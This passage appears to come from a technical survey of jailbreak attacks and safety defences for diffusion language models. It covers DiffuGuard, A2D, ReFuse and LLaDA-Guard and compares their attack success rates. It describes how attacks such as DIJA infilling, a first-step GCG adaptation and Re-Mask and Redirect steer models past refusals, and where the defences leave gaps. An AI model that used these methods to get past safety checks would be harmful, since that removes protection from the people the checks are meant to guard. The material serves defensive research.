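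RAEC had almost no effect on performance in solving mathematics problems or sorting news articles by topic. But when Wang and colleagues extended the rule from eight positions to 64, accuracy on the news task fell from 82.2% to 77.2%, so the rule sometimes inserts refusal words into harmless responses. Harmless questions about drugs or weapons would be a more demanding test.

### Randomness and repair

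Li and colleagues combined two changes to decoding in DiffuGuard. The first adds randomness to the choice of which predictions to keep. At step n of N, the decoder ranks the prediction at position i by

(1 − α_n) · p_i + α_n · r_i, with α_n = α_0 · (1 − (n − 1)/(N − 1))

where p_i is its confidence and r_i is a random number between 0 and 1. The randomness is strongest at the first step, where a refusal is most at risk, and falls to zero at the last.

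Moderate randomness rarely makes the decoder choose a refusal token with low confidence. If "sorry" has a confidence of 0.45 and "steps" has 0.80, then with α_n = 0.3, "sorry" ranks higher only when its random number exceeds that of "steps" by more than 0.82, which happens in 1.7% of cases. With α_n = 0.5, "sorry" ranks higher in 21% of cases, but the decoder then makes many other poor choices.

The second change is to check the first block for signs of an infilling attack and rewrite part of it if they appear. The decoder runs the request alone through the model, averages the activations, and compares this average with the one from the actual run, which includes any text the attacker has fixed. If the cosine distance between the two exceeds a threshold, the decoder masks a random share of the finished block and has the model fill it in again, forbidding the previous token at each masked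 position. LLaDA's usual decoder can't revise tokens it has committed in this way.

The check works only if the program can separate the original request from the attack. That is easy if the request is in the prompt and the attacker's text is in the response area. A jailbreak prompt mixes the two, so the check has nothing to compare.

The best-known result is a fall in the attack success rate from 47.9% to 14.7%, averaged over four diffusion models and six sets of attacks. The defence that achieved this includes a third component, a safety instruction added to the prompt.

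| Defence | Mean attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 47.9% |
| Safety instruction alone | 33.1% |
| DiffuGuard alone | 27.8% |
| Both | 14.7% |

When Li and colleagues removed one component at a time, the check and repair accounted for nearly all the protection against infilling. On LLaDA, DIJA succeeded on 51.9% of AdvBench requests against the complete method and 98.1% without the repair. The repair did not change the success rate of jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. Randomness lowered that rate only from 23.95% to 21.00%, and it also lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 74.5% to 71.7%. A company that is mainly concerned about infilling could keep the repair and leave out the randomness.

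*The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that builds on the Safety-Aware Denoiser, which steers the model's token probabilities away from unsafe text during denoising. The new method multiplies this correction at each position by a signal from the embeddings or activations that estimates how unsafe the token is, so suspicious tokens change most. The paper reports a better balance of safety, text quality and computation than existing methods. It also tests the method on uniform-state models, the family that includes DiffusionGemma, whereas the other defences in this section come from work on masked models.

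### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these results come from attacks that were not designed with the defence in mind. The exceptions vary widely in how much effort went into defeating it.

Jeung and colleagues added instructions to ReNeLLM prompts that were meant to stop the model from ending its response early. The attack's success rate fell from 17.5% to about 13% on the A2D version of LLaDA, and from 9.4% to below 4% on the A2D version of Dream. Because the added instructions weakened the attack, it is a poor test of the defence. The instructions were fixed, and searching for prompts that suppress the end-of-sequence token might produce a stronger attack.

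Xie and colleagues changed the target of three prompt attacks from the start of the response to the middle, where MOSA places its refusals. The attacks succeeded in 4% to 5% of cases. GCG, which targeted a phrase at the 30th token, succeeded in less than 4% of cases, but it had succeeded in only 2% on the original model. It is so hard to force text into the middle of a response through the prompt that this result is weak evidence about MOSA.

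In a stronger test, Yamabe and Sakuma adapted GCG to diffusion models by optimising the prompt for the model's predictions at the first denoising step. The attacker needs the weights but controls only the prompt. This attack succeeded on 58.0% of JailbreakBench requests to LLaDA's chat version, compared with 20.0% for a more direct adaptation that took about 20 times as long. Much of the earlier resistance to GCG therefore came from a poor fit between attack and model. The success rate was 28.0% after MOSA and 11.3% after recovery alignment. GCG normally uses the gradients of the model it attacks, so these two figures should reflect prompts optimised against the retrained weights.

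The most serious result for A2D is from *Re-Mask and Redirect*, the 2026 attack on the intermediate states of denoising. The attack succeeded on 76.1% of HarmBench requests to LLaDA's chat version before A2D training and on 89.9% after it. The test used 159 requests, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Singh's explanation is that A2D refuses with end-of-sequence tokens, which leave no refusal words for the attack to overcome. The ordinary model has committed 8.5 refusal tokens on average by step 16 of 64, and these make it harder to steer towards compliance. When Singh added the agreeable opening but left the committed refusal in place, the attack succeeded on only 5.7% of requests. Removing the refusal without adding an opening worked on 4.4%, because the model refused again.

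The 89.9% is hard to reconcile with A2D's own results, in which prefilling succeeded on 1.9% of requests. Both attacks start a largely masked response with an agreeable opening. Singh retrained the A2D model, so it may have learned the behaviour less thoroughly than the original. The openings and judges also differed. Testing both attacks on the same A2D weights would show whether the silent refusal explains the higher figure.

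*Re-Mask and Redirect* also reports that a check attributed to DiffuGuard detected only 14% of attacks. That check looks for unexpected changes in the number of masks. The check Li and colleagues describe compares activations, so it remains untested against this attack. RAEC's hardest test was PAIR, an adaptive attack, but it was limited to nine attempts per request.

The risk from attacks on intermediate states depends on who runs the model. Someone with the weights can change the decoder, and so can also switch off RAEC or DiffuGuard. Singh argues that commercial services are exposed as well, because Mercury 2 has an option that streams its intermediate tokens to the customer. However, the attack requires changing those tokens, and streaming only lets the customer read them.

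For a hosted model, attacks that need only the prompt or an infilling feature are the more realistic test. Ma and colleagues ran such a test on JailbreakBench, using their adaptive infilling attack against models retrained with A2D or with ordinary refusals. They scored each defended model on mathematics and programming as well as on attack success, which guards against rewarding a defence that stops attacks only by making the model less capable. They used the same attack procedure for every defence, which is less demanding than an attack built specifically to defeat A2D.

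## Checking a response for harm while it is being denoised

The stopping rule of a streaming classifier needs a growing prefix to score. Inside a block, a diffusion model has no such prefix, but each denoising step produces a new version of the row. The closest replacement for the stopping rule therefore counts steps:

n* = min { n : s(x, r_n) ≥ τ }

Here r_n is the row after step n, x is the request, s is the classifier's score and τ is the threshold. The rule works only if the score is still meaningful when most of the row is empty.

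### What a classifier can read between steps

A classifier could read the committed tokens, but the word that decides the meaning may still be missing. In the partial response "□ take them with alcohol", the missing word could be "Never" or "Always". A left-to-right model would have written that word first. DiffusionGemma fills unsettled positions with random words instead of masks, so a classifier would also need to know which words the sampler had accepted.

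A classifier could also read the draft, which is the model's top prediction at every position. The draft has no gaps, but it keeps changing. Wang and colleagues found that LLaDA can predict refusal words that it never commits, so a classifier that reads drafts could mistake a response for a refusal shortly before it turns harmful.

A probe can also read the network's activations, which exist at every position from the first step but change as the model fills in tokens. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on LLaDA's activations at different denoising steps and tested each one at other steps. A classifier that worked well at one step could do much worse at another. For checks before the first commitment, the best of three training mixtures used the first 16 states.

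A classifier trained only on prefixes would probably have similar trouble with half-denoised text. Developers could make training data by masking random tokens in labelled responses, much as A2D's training does. But the masks in real half-denoised text are not randomly placed, because most decoders commit confident predictions first, so text recorded during generation should be better training data.

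### When to check

A diffusion model's user doesn't need to see anything until a block or the whole response is finished. In this invented example, a 128-token response is harmful from token 41 onwards. An autoregressive model writes one token at a time. A diffusion model works in four blocks of 32 tokens and commits four tokens per step, for 32 steps in total. In the second block, each step commits three harmful tokens and one harmless one. The classifier flags the response once it contains ten harmful tokens, even if there are gaps between them.

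| Checking | Checks for a full response | Alarm after | Tokens already shown | Harmful tokens shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per token, autoregressive | 128 | token 50 | 49 | 9 |
| Per step, showing tokens as they pass | 32 | step 12 | 44 | 9 |
| Per step, showing only finished blocks | 32 | step 12 | 32 | 0 |
| Per block | 4 | step 16 | 32 | 0 |
| Final | 1 | step 32 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are calculated, not measured, and they assume that the classifier works as well on text with gaps as on complete text. If the service shows only finished blocks, checking every step instead of every block doesn't reduce the amount of text exposed and only stops the model four steps sooner.

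The checks may use more compute than they save. A separate classifier that rereads all 128 positions at each of 32 steps processes 4,096 tokens, compared with 128 for a single final check. Frequent checks also raise more false alarms. If each check independently has a 0.1% chance of flagging a harmless response, 32 checks would flag 3.2% of harmless responses and four would flag 0.4%.

A program that hides unfinished text can reduce false alarms by letting the model continue for a few more steps and stopping it only if the score stays high. With an autoregressive model that streams its text, waiting would show the user more of the harmful response. The program can also mask the suspicious tokens again and have the model refill them.

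Waiting for a complete response takes little time if the model is fast. At 1,000 tokens per second, a speed that DiffusionGemma exceeds when it serves a single user, 128 tokens take 0.13 seconds, compared with the 0.8-second delay from the 40-token buffer in the earlier streaming example. A response of several thousand tokens would still take seconds, so a service might check long responses block by block and short ones only at the end.

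### Does parallel decoding prevent intervention?

Wen and colleagues argue that an autoregressive model can reject a harmful continuation as it writes, for example through rejection sampling, which discards an unwanted candidate and draws another. They describe parallel decoding as "removing the opportunity to intervene during generation".

Denoising produces a complete intermediate row of tokens at every step, and the decoder computes the next row from it. Any program that runs the decoder can read that row, then stop generation or discard the step's new tokens and sample again. Several defences already act between steps, including RAEC, which commits refusal words early.

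Similar checks already exist for image diffusion models. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) describes several systems that look for unsafe content in these models' intermediate states. It also presents its own detector, which reads activations at early steps and stops flagged generations before the image is finished.

Large denoising steps leave fewer opportunities to check a response, because no check can come between tokens that the model commits in the same step. DiffusionGemma takes about 12 steps for a block of 256 tokens, an average of about 21 tokens per step. A program can still examine those tokens before it passes them to the next step. DIJA's high success rates are evidence that the models' own refusals fail, but they don't show what an outside classifier could catch.

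### Reading the end-of-sequence probability

After A2D training, a high end-of-sequence probability can serve as a warning signal, and the model already computes it at every step.

Jeung and colleagues used the probability of an end-of-sequence token to reject requests before the model had committed to any tokens. Their program reads this probability at the first open position during the first denoising step and stops immediately if it exceeds a threshold. Later positions would be misleading because end-of-sequence tokens also follow a short harmless reply such as "okay".

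They tested this on LLaDA 1.5 after A2D training. With a threshold of 0.9, refusals of the 520 harmful AdvBench requests were 6 times faster, and the over-refusal rate on XSTest was 1.6%. With a threshold of 0.8, refusals were 19.3 times faster, and over-refusals rose modestly. Since A2D alone had refused none of the harmless XSTest prompts, early rejection probably caused the over-refusals.

The speed-ups also give a rough estimate of how many requests the program rejected at the first step. If all other responses took the usual time, the program must have rejected at least 83% of requests immediately to achieve a sixfold speed-up, and about 95% to achieve a 19.3-fold speed-up. AdvBench requests are openly harmful, so these estimates may not apply to disguised ones.

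A disguised request may need checks at later steps. In one of Jeung and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for a fantasy story but dictates a harmful opening sentence. The model writes that sentence, then the end-of-sequence probability rises sharply and the response ends. This signal can therefore appear partway through, but the speed-ups were measured only for checks at the first step. The signal also depends on A2D training. In an ordinary LLaDA model, a high end-of-sequence probability doesn't necessarily indicate harm, because the model predicts many of these tokens as padding.

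### Classifying a response that has no words yet

ReFuse, the detector that Hazimeh and colleagues built, also decides before the model commits its first token. It needs no change to the model's weights. One linear classifier reads the average activations over the prompt, from a pass in which the network receives only the prompt. The other reads the average over the response positions while they are all still masked. If their scores are p_P and p_R, ReFuse rejects the request when

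λ · p_P + (1 − λ) · p_R ≥ τ

The researchers chose the weight λ and the threshold τ on validation data to balance missed attacks against unnecessary refusals. They trained both classifiers on the same balanced data, 2,048 harmful and harmless requests split into training, validation and test sets.

The table shows attack success rates on LLaDA's chat version. The last row gives the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the system refused.

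| Test | No defence | Prompt classifier | Response classifier | ReFuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain HarmBench requests | 13.89% | 1.11% | 1.67% | 1.11% |
| PAIR | 100.00% | 1.67% | 30.00% | 0.56% |
| ReNeLLM | 100.00% | 23.33% | 39.44% | 14.44% |
| PAD | 67.22% | 1.67% | 12.78% | 1.11% |
| DIJA | 97.14% | 63.43% | 6.29% | 8.57% |
| Average of all nine tests | 63.29% | 11.27% | 11.58% | 3.31% |
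| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 12.22% | 12.22% | 20.00% | 15.56% |

The two classifiers have almost the same average but miss different attacks. The prompt classifier caught nearly all PAIR attacks but missed most DIJA attacks, while the response classifier did much better on DIJA than on PAIR. Rejecting a request whenever either classifier flagged it lowered the average to 3.74%, but also meant refusing 20% of the XSTest prompts. Weighting the two scores did slightly better on attacks and caused fewer unnecessary refusals. ReFuse refused 0.74% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions.

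The separate pass for the prompt is worth the extra computation. In a version without it, both classifiers used the pass that includes the masked response, and DIJA's success rate rose from 8.57% to 26.86%, while refusals of ordinary questions rose to 4.63%. In LLaDA, even masks in the response can change the activations at the prompt. The full method adds only one pass to the 128 denoising steps used in these tests.

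#### What the response classifier detects

The response classifier seems to detect a harmful request more than a harmful answer. Hazimeh and colleagues grouped its scores by whether the model went on to refuse or comply. For harmful requests, the median score was 0.9999 when the model refused and 0.9984 when it complied. Harmless requests had medians close to zero, whether or not the model refused them. This is to be expected, since the training labels describe the request.

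ReFuse therefore filters requests, using the model's preparation for a response. It would reject a harmful request that the model would have answered safely, and it can't detect harm that develops later from an innocent-looking request. The response itself would still need to be checked.

Detection this early is also possible without diffusion. *ForeSight* (2026) trains a predictor on an autoregressive model's activations after the first decoding step. Its labels record whether the finished response was harmful, so it learns to forecast the model's behaviour instead of classifying the request. However, a masked diffusion model computes activations at all the future positions, which an ordinary autoregressive model doesn't.

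#### Other models and adaptive attacks

ReFuse was nearly as effective on LLaDA 1.5, where the attack success rate, averaged over nine tests, fell from 61.05% to 3.99%. On Dream the average fell from 44.27% to 13.23%, but the detector hardly affected one attack, ReNeLLM, which still succeeded on 87.22% of requests.

The results on LLaDA also held when the researchers changed the response length or the rule for committing tokens. On plain HarmBench requests with the confidence rule, the undefended model's rate rose from 0.56% at 64 tokens to 43.33% at 512, while the rate with ReFuse rose from 0% to 3.33%. The detector acts before the decoder commits any tokens, so changing the commitment rule can't affect its decision.

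An attacker who can see the detector's score succeeds more often. Hazimeh and colleagues gave the PAIR attack this score as feedback, and the attack succeeded on 11.11% of harmful goals after nine rounds of rewriting. They did not test attacks that use the classifiers' gradients, which could be stronger.

### Checks after the first block

Lee and colleagues came closer to checking the response itself. After LLaDA finishes its first block of 32 tokens, a classifier with about 4,000 parameters takes the average activations at the committed positions as input. If it flags the block, the program masks the block again along with part of the prompt, and the model regenerates both. Throughout generation, the program also pushes the activations at masked positions towards those of a refusal when the sequence seems harmful.

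Lee and colleagues found that harm signals grow during denoising, which supports checking a block after it is finished. ReFuse can work earlier because it mainly detects the harmful request, which is present from the start.

On JailbreakBench requests to LLaDA's chat version, the complete defence lowered the success rate of supplying an agreeable opening from 32.7% to 0.7%. DIJA's rate fell only from 85.5% to 63.4%. On Dream, DIJA's rate barely changed, from 35.8% to 36.0%. The complete defence includes both the check and the change to the activations, so these results don't show how many harmful blocks the classifier caught.

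The check runs only once, so in the worked example, where harm begins at token 41, the first block would pass and nothing would examine the rest. DiffuGuard also repairs only the first block. Li and colleagues chose this to limit the delay and because the first block strongly influences the later ones. This may work against attacks that steer a response from the beginning, but it does not cover responses that turn harmful later.

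DiffuGuard also performed worse in other researchers' tests. Its developers reported that DIJA attacks on LLaDA succeeded 51.9% of the time with DiffuGuard in place. For the same attack and model, Lee and colleagues measured 76.5% on JailbreakBench, and Hazimeh and colleagues measured 94.29% on HarmBench. The requests, judges and decoder settings differed, but at least half of the attacks succeeded in all three tests.

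### Scoring text with gaps

A score can handle gaps by design. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, compare the row at each step with a collection of known unsafe texts. If a fraction α of the tokens should be visible at that step, the probability of the current row r, given that it came from the unsafe text u, is

q(r | u) = α^(number of matching tokens) · (1 − α)^(number of masks)

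A mask matches any text, so only the visible tokens distinguish one text from another. In this strict form, a single mismatched token makes the probability zero, so the researchers use a looser version in practice. The more closely the row resembles the unsafe texts, the more strongly the method steers the next predictions away from them.

Yusuf and colleagues found that 500 to 1,000 unsafe texts were enough to get nearly all of the safety benefit. Their method changes the response rather than stopping it, although a program could in principle use the same score to decide when to stop it. The strict comparison goes position by position, so the same dangerous sentence could match poorly if it were shifted by one word.

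Another approach is to build the classifier from a model that has already learned to read masked text. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, adapted LLaDA into a guard called LLaDA-Guard. It measures how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" explain a response y to a request x:

s = log p(y | x, unsafe) − log p(y | x, safe)

If the response has a log-probability of −200 under "unsafe" and −203 under "safe", the score is the difference, 3, which corresponds to a 95% probability that the response is unsafe. To estimate these log-probabilities, the guard hides a random 15% of the tokens and measures how well it can restore them under each label, using three sets of masks per label.

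LLaDA-Guard had an average F1 score of 84.91 on six benchmarks of finished text, about the same as WildGuard, an autoregressive guard (84.83). Its confidence matched its accuracy more closely than that of any other guard in the comparison. It was also less affected by where the harmful words appeared in a long prompt, which could be useful when a model may write the end of a response first.

In principle, LLaDA-Guard could score the committed tokens in an unfinished response and leave the open positions masked. Lek and colleagues came closest to testing this when they revealed prompts from left to right in steps of 10%. Their guard's confidence tended to rise gradually, while the autoregressive guards often jumped to near certainty at a single phrase. However, they tested only growing prefixes, whereas a half-denoised response has gaps between its words and may be mostly masks.

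Running the guard at every step would take a lot of compute. Each check requires six passes through an 8-billion-parameter network, one for each combination of three sets of masks and two labels. The response in the worked example would need 32 checks, or 192 passes, which is six times as many as the model needs to write it. Checking once per block would take 24 passes, and a single check at the end would take six.

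No published study appears to have run a separate output classifier on partly denoised text at every step and reported both how much harm it caught and how often it raised false alarms. The existing evidence comes from checks before generation, checks of activations after the first block, and methods that steer the model.

### What developers have disclosed about filtering

Makers of diffusion models have said little about filtering. In a report by The Decoder, Brendan O'Donoghue of Google DeepMind says that Gemini Diffusion can reach 2,000 tokens per second on programming tasks, including the time for safety checks. The system therefore had some safety check, but he doesn't say whether it covered the request, the intermediate rows or the finished response.

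Inception Labs' *Introducing Mercury* lists the ability to edit output and align it with objectives such as safety as a future capability of diffusion models, not as a filter already in use. In its model card for DiffusionGemma, NVIDIA (2026) calls for testing and validation before deployment to ensure that a system meets safety standards, so whoever runs the model chooses the filter.

A service that streams intermediate tokens, as Mercury 2 can, shows users unfinished text, so a user could record a harmful word even if a later step replaced it. The service would have to check each row before sending it, because a per-block or final check would come too late.
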